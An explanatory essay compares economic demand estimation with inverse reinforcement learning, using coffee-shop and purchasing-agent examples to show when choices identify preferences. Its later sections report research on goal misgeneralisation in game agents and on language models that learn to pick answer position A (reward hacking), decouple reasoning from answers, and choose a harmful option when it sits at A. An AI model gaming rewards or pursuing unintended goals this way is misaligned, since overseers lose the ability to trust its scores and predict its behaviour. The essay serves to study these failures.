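# Inferring preferences from choices with limited variation: demand estimation and the reward functions of AI systems

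## Preferences, choices and what it means to identify them

In economics, demand estimation infers what consumers want from what they buy. It estimates how much a higher price deters them and how much they value each attribute of a product, and uses this to predict what they would buy at prices nobody has yet charged. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, similarly infers a reward function from an agent's actions. This function assigns a number to every action the agent could take in every situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to the older economic idea of revealed preference. Both fields face the difficulty that different preferences can produce identical behaviour if the situations that would distinguish them never arise.

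An AI agent buys supplies for a company. In every purchase on record, it chose the cheaper of two similar items. The company wants to know what the agent would do if the cheaper item were harmful, such as a cleaning fluid that injures the people who use it. The agent may respond only to price, or it may be willing to pay much more to avoid harm but never have needed to, because both items were always safe. Both explanations fit every past purchase, but they lead to opposite predictions about the harmful item. The company is asking for a counterfactual, a prediction of behaviour under conditions that nobody has observed.

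### What the two fields try to recover

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives a higher number to an option the consumer likes better. IRL instead uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The state is everything relevant to the current decision. For the purchasing agent, this is the items on sale, their prices and the money left in the budget. A policy (π) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Transition probabilities (T) describe how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. For example, a purchase today leaves less money tomorrow, and the cheap item may sell out. The observer sees the policy, or a sample of actions from it, and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

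Reward and utility amount to the same thing when a purchase has no later consequences. An agent whose choices do have later consequences also weighs future reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the economists' model of such choices is nearly identical to a leading IRL model.

Economists want to know preferences, not just past sales, so that they can predict what happens when something changes. Berry and Haile (2021), in *Foundations of Demand Estimation*, regard features of demand as critical to most questions about market power. Gandhi and Nevo (2021), in *Empirical Models of Demand and Supply in Differentiated Products Industries*, give the example of how a merger, a regulation or a new product affects consumers. They add that researchers can use a known demand function to work out firms' costs, which they rarely observe.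 Their opening example is Timothy Bresnahan's study of the American car market, where manufacturers sold more cars at lower prices in 1955 than in 1954 or 1956. Bresnahan estimated how readily buyers switched between models, then used this to calculate the mark-ups that collusion and competition would each have produced. He found that collusion fitted the data for 1954 and 1956, while competition fitted the data for 1955.

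Denmark is a case closer to the purchasing agent's. It has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has hardly varied, so past sales alone cannot show what a large cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated a model of car ownership and trading in Denmark, recovered the preferences that would explain behaviour under the existing tax, and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. These results depend on assumptions about preferences because the simulated taxes are well outside the observed range.

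Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, originally proposed IRL as a way for machines to acquire a skill from an expert and as a way to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Engineers have put more effort into the first use. It is hard to write down a reward for driving well, but easier to record good drivers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

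The two purposes have different standards of success. Skalse and Abate point out that a designer who wants a machine to imitate an expert needs only a reward that produces good imitation, not the expert's true preferences. Someone trying to understand what an agent wants does need the agent's true preferences. This is the case for the company with the purchasing agent, because it already has a good description of what the agent does with safe items.

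It also observes a different agent from most users of IRL, who infer people's preferences in order to train machines. Here the observed agent is the AI system, and the reward to be inferred is the system's own. Some recent work also treats the AI system as the observed agent. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies IRL to language models to reconstruct the incentives that training on human feedback gave them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions an AI system might take, given that its past behaviour does not fully determine its internal model of the world. An AI system may not maximise any fixed reward, and Skalse and Abate note that some natural patterns of preference do not fit any reward function. Attributing a reward function to the system is therefore a modelling assumption, which may describe its choices well or badly.

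### Identification, estimation and what lies between knowing and not knowing

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen uses of the word "identification" in econometrics and traces them to a single idea. Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would leave only one possible value for it. If two values would remain possible, Lewbel calls them observationally equivalent. For example, if an agent's record contains only safe items, caring only about price and caring about both price and harm are observationally equivalent.

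Estimation comes after identification. It means getting a good value from a finite sample, and it improves with more data. After 50 purchases, all of the cheaper item, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent picks the more expensive one less than about 6 per cent of the time. After 5,000 such purchases, that limit falls to about 0.06 per cent. But if the items are all safe, even 5,000 purchases provide no information about how the agent weighs harm. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about IRL in general: even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not identify its reward function.

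The phrase "of the kind available" is an important restriction. Lewbel gives the example of an experimenter who sets a temperature, records an outcome, and can repeat this any number of times. Repetition reveals the full distribution of outcomes, but only at the temperatures tried, and nobody can run the experiment at a million degrees. The temperatures tried are the support of the data. For the purchasing agent, a harmful cheap item lies outside the support, and observing more of the same purchases will not bring it inside.

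Data that cannot identify a single value can still narrow the range of possible values. Lewbel illustrates this partial identification with an economist who knows the average share of their budgets that households spend on food and wants to know the average share they spend on clothing. Shares cannot be negative and must add up to one, so if food takes 30 per cent on average, clothing takes between zero and 70 per cent. More data on food will never shrink that range, but the range is still informative and requires few assumptions.

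IRL programs usually return one reward function rather than a range, and a reader can easily take it for the answer. Ng and Russell derived the full set of rewards that would make an observed policy optimal, found that it was large, and called the problem degeneracy. They then suggested heuristics for choosing one reward from the set. Rawat and Rust similarly describe later IRL algorithms as different principles for selecting one reward from the many that fit. The algorithm's designer chooses the principle, so if two candidate rewards assign different values to the harmful cleaning fluid, the program's selection between them is no evidence about the agent.

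What the data identify also depends on what the analyst assumes. Lewbel holds that identification requires a model even in a randomised experiment, and Chen (2025), in *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, addresses the complaint that predictions from structural demand models seem to depend on the model. In IRL the crucial assumption is the one that links reward to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) includes a reward of zero for everything among the rewards that can explain an agent's behaviour. If no action earns more than any other, every action is optimal, including always buying the cheaper item. But a zero reward explains that behaviour only if the analyst assumes nothing more than that the agent takes some optimal action. Suppose instead that the agent chooses an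 option more often the more it values it, and chooses equally valued options equally often. A zero reward then implies an even split between the two items, so the agent's record of always buying the cheaper one rules it out.

### The logit rule and its two harmless normalisations

The standard assumption of this second sort is the logit choice rule, or softmax as machine-learning researchers call it. Let uⱼ be the utility of option j, and let σ, the noise scale, measure how erratic the choices are. The probability of choosing j is

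P(j) = exp(uⱼ/σ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ/σ)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. As σ falls towards zero, the agent takes the best option every time. As σ grows without limit, the agent chooses at random.

Economists derive the logit formula by adding a random term to each option's utility, which the chooser knows and the researcher does not, and assuming that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The formula follows exactly if the terms are independent and have a type 1 extreme value distribution. IRL researchers often derive it by assuming instead, as Rawat and Rust explain, that the agent values randomising for its own sake. Others interpret the randomness as mistakes. For a single choice, all three interpretations give the same formula.

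Divide the probability of one option by that of another and take logarithms, and the sums cancel:

log[P(1)/P(2)] = (u₁ − u₂)/σ

Choices between these two options can reveal only the right-hand side. It contains the difference in utilities divided by the noise scale, so the analyst has to fix the level and scale of utility by assumption.

Choices do not identify the level of utility. Adding a constant c to the utility of every option multiplies every exponential in the logit rule by exp(c/σ), which cancels between numerator and denominator and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. An agent that likes everything on the menu can therefore behave identically to one that dislikes everything on it. In the models that Gandhi and Nevo review, the analyst fixes the level by assigning zero utility to the "outside option" of buying none of the products, so every other utility is relative to buying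 nothing. A consumer's income also cancels out of the simplest models because it adds the same amount to the utility of every option.

The other is the unit of utility. Doubling every utility and σ leaves each ratio u/σ unchanged, so the probabilities don't change either. Analysts commonly set σ to 1, which amounts to measuring utility in units of noise.

Values that an analyst fixes because the data cannot determine them go by the name of normalisations. Lewbel's test for a harmless one (a "free" normalisation) is whether it leaves the quantities that anyone cares about unchanged. The purchasing agent can serve to try this out, with one adjustment. The logit rule gives every option some chance, so no finite utilities will produce an agent that always buys the cheaper item; such a record shows only that price matters a great deal relative to noise. Consider instead a slightly erratic agent,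 which takes the cheaper of two safe items 88 times in 100 when their prices differ by two dollars. Write its utility as

u = −α × price − η × harm

where α is the price coefficient, the utility lost per dollar, η is the weight on harm, and harm equals 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a safe one. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, and the price gap is two dollars, so α/σ is about 1.

The record contains no information about η. If η/σ were 6, the agent would pay up to η/α, or six dollars, to avoid a harmful item, ignoring noise. This figure does not depend on the normalisation, because doubling α, η and σ together leaves it unchanged. The weight η does depend on it. If an analyst sets σ to 1 for two agents and finds a weight of 6 for one and 3 for the other, the second may care less about harm, or it may care just as much and choose twice as erratically. The analyst can remove this ambiguity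 by comparing how many dollars each agent would pay to avoid a harmful item.

Whether a normalisation is free depends on how the analyst uses it. Lewbel's example is a survey that asks people whether they would pay more than a stated sum for a product. The analyst wants utility in dollars, so the coefficient on the stated sum must be minus one, and any other unit gives the wrong willingness to pay. Fixing the outside option's utility at zero is free for a single choice, but Lewbel warns that it restricts preferences when choices extend over time.

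Unlike those conventions, leaving harm out of the utility function can affect the answer to the company's question. It sets η to zero, although a record of safe items fits any other value equally well. If the cheaper item becomes harmful and the price gap stays at two dollars, an agent with η/σ equal to 0 still buys it 88% of the time. The figure is 50% when η/σ is 2 and about 2% when it is 6. An analyst who assumes only that harm never makes an item more attractive can conclude that the agent would buy the harmful item at most 88% of the time, but cannot establish a lower bound above zero.

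## How variation in prices and attributes reveals tastes

To learn how strongly price deters buyers, an analyst has to see them face more than one price. Take a shop that sells one kind of coffee to customers who either buy a bag or leave without one. If the analyst sets the noise scale σ to 1 and the utility of leaving without coffee to 0, the logit rule becomes

log[s/(1 − s)] = δ − αp

where s is the share of customers who buy at price p. The left-hand side is the log-odds of buying, which are zero when half of the customers buy and negative when fewer do. The term δ is the utility a bag would have if it were free, and α is the price coefficient.

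Suppose the price is always $2 and half of the customers buy. The log-odds are then zero, so δ = 2α, which is one equation with two unknowns. Customers who like coffee a little and hardly mind the price (δ = 1, α = 0.5) would buy as often as customers who like it a lot and mind the price a lot (δ = 6, α = 3). Every pair with δ = 2α fits the data, no matter how many customers the analyst observes at $2.

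The pairs imply different sales at $3, where the log-odds are 2α − 3α = −α:

| α | δ | Share buying at $2 | Share buying at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 5% |

The shop can therefore separate them by charging $3 for a while. Writing L(p) for the log-odds at price p, and subtracting one price's log-odds from the other's to remove δ, gives

α = [L(p₁) − L(p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)

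If 27 per cent buy at $3, the log-odds are about −1, so α is 1 and δ is 2. These estimates assume that nothing else affecting sales, such as the quality of the beans, changed along with the price, and that the log-odds fall in a straight line as the price rises. Testing the second assumption takes a third price, because a straight line passes through any two points. The line through these two implies that 12 per cent of customers would buy at $4. If 20 per cent bought, the relationship would not be a straight line.

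### Small price changes

Any second price identifies α in principle, even $2.01. In practice the size of the change matters a great deal. With n customers at each price, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is roughly

SE(α) ≈ √[1/(n s₁(1 − s₁)) + 1/(n s₂(1 − s₂))] / |p₂ − p₁|

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares who buy at the two prices. Let the true α be 1 and n be 1,000. Prices of $2 and $3 give a standard error of about 0.1, and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.2. Prices of $2 and $2.10 give a standard error of about 0.9. The interval then runs from about −0.8 to 2.8, which includes customers who ignore the price and even customers who prefer to pay more. The sampling noise in the numerator is nearly the same in both cases, but the second analyst divides it by 0.1 instead of 1. To match the precision of the one-dollar change, the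 shop would need about 88,000 customers at each price.

Economists call this weak identification. Unlimited data would determine α, but a sample of ordinary size hardly narrows it down. An analyst who checks only whether the price varied at all will miss the problem.

Prices are informative when some customers buy at them and others don't, so a bigger price change is not always better. Under the same assumptions, the standard error falls to about 0.05 when the second price is $5. At $10, only about one customer in 3,000 would buy, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no sales. We could then infer that α is at least about 0.7, but not whether it is 1 or 3.

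### Price levels, relative prices and the set of products

With several products, the analyst also needs to know where customers go when they give one up. Let the shop now sell a house blend to 40 per cent of its customers, a similar dark roast to 20 per cent and a decaffeinated coffee to 20 per cent, while the remaining 20 per cent buy nothing. Different price changes reveal different things about these customers, as the model in Monardo (2026), in *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets*, makes explicit. For each product j,

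log(sⱼ/s₀) + Gⱼ = xⱼβ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ

Here s₀ is the share who buy nothing, xⱼ contains product j's observed characteristics, β contains their weights, and ξⱼ is whatever the analyst cannot observe about the product. The term Gⱼ corrects the logit rule based on how product j compares with its rivals in sales, price and characteristics. Setting Gⱼ to zero gives the ordinary logit model.

If the shop raises all three prices by a dollar, the differences between them stay the same, so in this model the coffees still sell in the ratio 2:1:1. The odds that a customer buys any coffee are multiplied by exp(−α). With α = 1, those odds fall from 4 to about 1.5, and the share of customers who buy something falls from 80 to 60 per cent. As in the two-price calculation, this fall reveals α. But because the coffees' relative shares don't change, the price rise does not show which coffees are close substitutes.

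Suppose instead that the shop raises only the price of the house blend, and its share drops from 40 to 25 per cent. Under the logit rule, the lost customers spread over the other options in proportion to their existing shares, so the dark roast, the decaffeinated coffee and buying nothing each gain five points. If people who like the house blend see the dark roast as its closest substitute, the dark roast might gain eleven points and the others two each. Both patterns are consistent with the original sales figures, and we can distinguish them only if relative prices or the products on the shelf change.

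Monardo therefore looks to market-wide changes in costs, taxes or fees to help identify α, and to outside changes in the set of products to help identify G. One event can help identify both, since a common cost increase may raise some prices more than others. Relative variation between products generally does not identify α on its own. If an analyst subtracts the market average from a characteristic in every market, so that only differences between products remain, that characteristic's weight in β cannot be separated from an unrestricted G.

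An accurate estimate of average price sensitivity does not guarantee accurate predictions of a tax's effects. Monardo fitted this model and a more standard one to American beer sales in 2,808 markets, and the two gave similar average responses to price. But for a tax on imported beer equal to 10 per cent of its initial price, Monardo's model predicted a 6.92 per cent rise in domestic beer prices, while the standard one predicted a 1.53 per cent rise.

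Berry and Haile (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data*, add that even price variation unrelated to anything else is generally not enough to identify price elasticities, the percentage changes in sales that follow a one per cent change in price. Random price changes show how sales respond on average, whereas an elasticity describes the response in a particular market, with its own unobserved product qualities. But Berry and Haile also find that analysts can often substitute one kind of variation for another, for example by using data on individual buyers in place of some instruments.

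Withdrawing a product from sale is the most drastic change to its price, and *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) likens it to setting the price to infinity. A seller who can choose what to offer can find out which products are close substitutes with few experiments, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of products. For example, a seller can give each of 1,000 products a different ten-digit binary number and run ten experiments, withdrawing every product whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, every product whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two products differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment offers one of them without the other, which withdrawing products at random would not guarantee.

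### Attributes that never vary and attributes that move together

Choices don't reveal the taste for an attribute that never varies, just as the purchasing agent's record of safe items didn't reveal its weight on harm. If all the coffee in the shop is organic, the customers' taste for organic coffee is part of δ. The shop can still predict sales when it changes only its prices, but it can't predict sales of a bag that isn't organic.

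Carson, Louviere and colleagues (1994), in *Experimental Analysis of Choice*, give insufficient variation in market data as one of the main reasons for running choice experiments. In these experiments, people choose between made-up products, so the researchers control how the attributes vary. The researchers still have to design the options carefully, because if one option is better than the others in every respect, everyone should choose it, and the choice reveals nothing about how people trade one attribute against another. The purchasing agent's record contains only choices like this, since the cheaper item was always just as safe. A useful experiment would make the safer item cost more. Carson and colleagues also warn that people don't take implausible options, such as a low-end Mercedes, seriously, which limits how far an experiment can vary an attribute.

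The same difficulty arises when robots learn a reward function from human demonstrations. In an example from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping it upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy with the cup to show it. Merker and colleagues write the probability of a movement τ as proportional to

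exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is the weight the person puts on it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that weight. When βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ gives the observed movements the same probability.

Their method assumes that people hold steady the features they are paying attention to, so it treats features that vary widely across the demonstrations as uncertain. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. With both a simulated and a real arm, this recovered the person's reward better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose which pairs of movements a person should compare, and recovers the reward faster than standard methods for choosing questions. However, an error in the diagnosis carries over into the questions,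 and one kind seems hard to avoid. If the laptop always stood at the far edge of the table, its distance would vary little whatever the person wanted, so low variation would not show that the person was paying attention to it.

If two attributes always vary together, we can't infer from choices how much customers value each one. Suppose some bags of coffee carry both an organic label and a fair-trade label, and the rest carry neither. Let β₁ be the weight on the organic label and β₂ the weight on the fair-trade label. If 88 per cent of customers choose a labelled bag over a plain one at the same price, then β₁ + β₂ is about 2, but the data don't determine how to divide that total between the labels. The weights could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. These imply, respectively, that 88, 73 or 50 per cent of customers would choose a new bag with only the organic label over a plain one at the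 same price.

A few exceptions can be enough to resolve this, and the precision of the estimate depends on their number rather than their share of the data. If 2 per cent of 10,000 choices are between a plain bag and one with only the organic label, the analyst has 200 informative choices. When β₁ is 1, its estimate then has a standard error of about 0.16. In a sample of 1,000 choices, the same 2 per cent would give 20 informative choices and a standard error of about 0.5.

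### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI agents on video game levels designed so that two attributes always occurred together. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so their layouts differ, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Getting the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward in every training level.

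The agent learned to reliably reach the end of the levels. Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

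How often the agent got the coin is a poor measure of whether it seeks the coin, because the coin is often in its way. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving after passing it.

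The agent's behaviour fits the goal of reaching the wall at the end as well as the goal of going right. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and continued to the right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The agent's movements and the critic's estimates therefore point to different goals, neither of which is getting the coin.

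Langosco and colleagues compare their result with a distinction that Amin and Singh drew for IRL in 2016. Some reward functions are indistinguishable because one is a rescaling of the other, which is like measuring utility in a different unit. Others make the same behaviour optimal in the situations observed but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. New situations can separate only the second kind. For example, levels with the coin in the middle separate a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the right-hand end.

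When just 2 per cent of training levels also had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin far more often in the tests, and they did so more often still as that share rose. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and it still learned to collect coins anywhere. A similar change worked less well in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

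### How much variation training needs

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. They prove that when such levels are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal can be an acceptable result of training. If rewards are scaled so that an agent scores between 0 and 1 in each level, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others. When 2 per cent of levels are distinguishing, its average score is at most 0.02 below the best possible, and training that stops within 0.02 of the best may never correct it. The share of distinguishing levels needed to correct the agent depends on how close to the best score training gets, so 2 per cent is not a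 general rule.

Training an agent differs in this respect from estimating the weight on a coffee label. An analyst with 2 per cent of exceptions can accumulate more of them by waiting for more data, but adding training levels in the same proportions leaves the agent's average loss unchanged. Longer training can help by bringing the agent closer to the best score, but when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for substantially longer in one of their environments, the improvement was slight.

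The experiments used three simple mazes with a mouse as the agent. In two of them, the mouse had to find cheese, which usually lay in a corner in one maze and on a dish in the other. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests, but keys were usually scarce, so collecting them was a good strategy. With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes unless about 10 per cent of levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

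Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to train agents on the levels where they have the most regret, which is the gap between their score and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels with the cheese elsewhere, so those levels become a larger share of its training. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels. The method can fail if distinguishing levels never arise and the program that edits levels cannot create them. It also requires a good estimate of the best possible score. In the maze with keys, the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from the agent's own past results.

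A developer can use this method because they know the intended reward. Someone who only observes the finished agent cannot calculate its regret and has to guess which attributes to separate.

### What decides the goal when training does not

When two goals earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward determines which one the model learns. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that starts as a mixture of fixed policies. Reinforcement learning eliminates the policies that earn less than the maximum reward. Among those that tie for the maximum, policies with more initial weight increase their lead over the others, so an initial bias grows even though the reward does not favour it.

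They also built such a mixture into a small language model. One policy answered multiple-choice questions under label A and refused under label B, and the other did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions with label A raised the model's accuracy on those questions from 40 to 63 per cent, but its accuracy on identical questions with label B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Because the researchers had put both policies in the model, the experiment shows only that a training score can rise while the model fails completely on other inputs.

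Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied unintended biases. They trained agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then tested them in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Training did not determine whether an agent taught to reach a red cross should choose a red ring or a blue cross. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the logit rule to turn differences in scores into probabilities. These probabilities still correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73 per cent of the pairs they had left out when fitting the scores.

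Their explanation of where the scores come from closely resembles the two coffee labels. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on a red cross raises v(red) + v(cross) until it reaches some level V. How the total divides depends on the salience of each feature, meaning how readily the agent's network learns to value it. If both values start at zero and training on one feature does not affect any other, then

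v(cross) / V = s²(cross) / [s²(cross) + s²(red)]

where s is salience. A shape twice as salient as the colour ends up with 80 per cent of the value. The reward fixes the sum, and the network's bias divides it.

In these experiments, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Both groups trained agents on images of mazes with the same learning algorithm, so an observer cannot assume that agents of this kind generalise by shape.

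The order of training mattered too. Agents that Brown and Young trained on one object and then on another still valued features of the first. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. A record of an agent's training can thus provide evidence about its goals that its behaviour in training does not. Economists seldom have such a record for consumers. So far the evidence comes from one type of network in simple mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of objects.

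Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a version of the CoinRun experiment on language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always in position A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. In the test, the correct answer could be in any of four positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing. After the same training with shuffled answers, it chose A 33 per cent of the time and got 67 per cent right. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained on the same questions and rewards mostly continued to solve the problems, so the training data alone did not determine which goal a model learned.

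The models' written reasoning contained information that their answers did not. Another model judged that Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct solution in its reasoning and then selected a wrong option in 66 per cent of test responses. A stricter check, which compared only the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the figure at 19 per cent. By either measure, Qwen2.5-3B could do the maths for some of the questions it got wrong.

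Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful course of action and honest work. The version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with the answer always at A chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of 50 samples when that option was at A, and never when the researchers swapped the two options without changing their wording. An observer who saw only the first set of choices might conclude that the model preferred harm. The test used a single question, but the swap separated position from content, just as moving the coin separated the coin from the end of the level.

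Adding the missing variation afterwards did not always undo the training. When Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers, some went back to solving the problems, but others still favoured A, especially on other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, two of the retrained versions of Llama 3.2-3B chose A 76 and 72 per cent of the time.

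## When the variation depends on the agent or on the test

The coffee shop's two prices revealed α because nothing else changed along with the price. Shops rarely set prices that way. They charge more where they expect customers to pay more, often for reasons that don't appear in the analyst's data. Suppose the log-odds that a customer buys a bag are

L = 2 − p + ξ

where p is the price and ξ is quality that customers notice and the analyst doesn't, such as the freshness of the beans. The true price coefficient is 1. In one town ξ is 0 and the shop charges $2. In another the beans are fresher, so ξ is 1, and the shop charges $3. The log-odds are 0 in both towns, so half of the customers buy in each. An analyst who compares the towns gets α = 0 and concludes that price doesn't matter. If ξ were 1.5 in the second town, 62 per cent would buy at the higher price, and customers would seem to enjoy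 paying more.

A price change caused by something other than ξ would correct this, but data from more customers in the same two towns would not. If the first shop raises its price to $3 because its supplier charges more for the same beans, ξ stays at 0, the log-odds fall to −1 and 27 per cent of customers buy. Comparing this with the shop's earlier sales gives α = 1.

Economists call a price endogenous when it is correlated with influences on demand that they can't observe. The supplier's price increase is an instrument, which has to move the price and affect demand only through the price.

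### What an instrument does

With an instrument, the analyst does not need to find two situations with the same ξ. It is enough that ξ is the same on average whether the instrument is high or low. Take four towns, two of which have a high wholesale cost:

| Wholesale cost | Unseen quality ξ | Price | Log-odds of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | $2 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | $3 | 0 |
| High | 0 | $3 | −1 |
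| High | 1 | $4 | −1 |

A straight line fitted to the four prices and log-odds has a slope of −0.5, which puts α at half its true value. Comparing the averages of the low-cost and high-cost towns gives the correct value. The low-cost towns have an average price of $2.50 and average log-odds of 0, while the high-cost towns average $3.50 and −1. Log-odds fall by 1 as the price rises by $1, so α is 1.

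In general, let z be the instrument and write L = δ − αp + ξ. Taking the covariance of each side with z gives

Cov(z, L) = −α Cov(z, p) + Cov(z, ξ)

If z affects demand only through the price, the last term is zero and α = −Cov(z, L)/Cov(z, p). Cov(z, p) must also differ from zero, which we can check in the data. If wholesale costs barely move the price, the estimate will be as imprecise as one from a ten-cent price change.

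The sales figures in this example can't show whether Cov(z, ξ) is zero, because the analyst never sees ξ. Suppose the wholesale cost rose because frost damaged the crop, and the surviving beans also taste worse. If the frost raises the price by a dollar and lowers ξ by 0.5, the log-odds fall by 1.5 and the formula gives an α of 1.5 instead of the true value of 1. The analyst has to argue from knowledge of the coffee trade that the cost increase did not affect quality.

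### Many products, and products that firms design

Real markets contain many products, each with its own ξ, and buyers with different tastes. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes dealt with both in a 1995 study of the American car market, and much of the later work on demand builds on their approach. The analyst first guesses how tastes vary among buyers. Given that guess, a computer finds the average utility each product would need to reproduce the observed market shares. Subtracting the contributions of price and observed characteristics leaves an estimate of each product's ξ. If the guess is right, ξ should be uncorrelated with the instruments, so the program adjusts the guess until the correlation is as close to zero as possible.

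Some of their instruments were the characteristics of competing products. A car with many similar rivals usually has a smaller mark-up than one with few, so the rivals' characteristics affect its price, but a larger engine in a rival does not make the car itself nicer to drive. The argument fails if firms choose characteristics with ξ in mind, for example if a firm designs a rival to a car because that car is unexpectedly popular.

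With only market-level data, an analyst who doesn't assume a particular formula for demand usually needs one instrument for every price and another for every quantity, which makes six for a shop with three coffees. The analyst recovers the unseen qualities by working backwards from prices and market shares, and has to separate the roles of the two. Cost changes affect shares only by changing prices, so they can't separate the two roles.

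In *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data*, Berry and Haile show that data linking individual consumers' traits to their choices halve the number of instruments required, leaving only those for prices. Customers in one town face the same prices and the same unseen product qualities, ξ, but differ in, say, income or distance from the shop. Comparing them shows how choices respond to these differences with ξ held fixed. It can't show how choices respond to price, because price doesn't vary within the town, so data from a single market are not enough. Berry and Haile warn that studies of one market may depend on an assumed functional form without their readers noticing.

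Their result requires data on at least as many consumer traits as there are products. The traits must also vary enough that at least one pattern of choices occurs in every market, though the group of consumers who choose that way can differ from market to market. Berry and Haile give the example of an election in which some group in every city splits 40 per cent for one party and 40 per cent for the other, while the rest abstain. That group might have to be more educated in a city that is conservative for reasons the analyst can't see. The analyst can check in the data whether the traits vary enough, which isn't possible for the condition on an instrument's other effects.

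Borusyak, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics*, consider firms that choose characteristics with demand in mind. They show that market-level data can still identify the effects of price changes if there are outside shocks to prices, such as changes in exchange rates in the countries where carmakers build their cars. Their method combines each shock with the product's characteristics and subtracts the combination's expected value given those characteristics. For example, let z be a price shock that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the product's characteristic x and its unseen quality ξ. Then xz averages zero and is uncorrelated with ξ, even if the firm chose x because of ξ.

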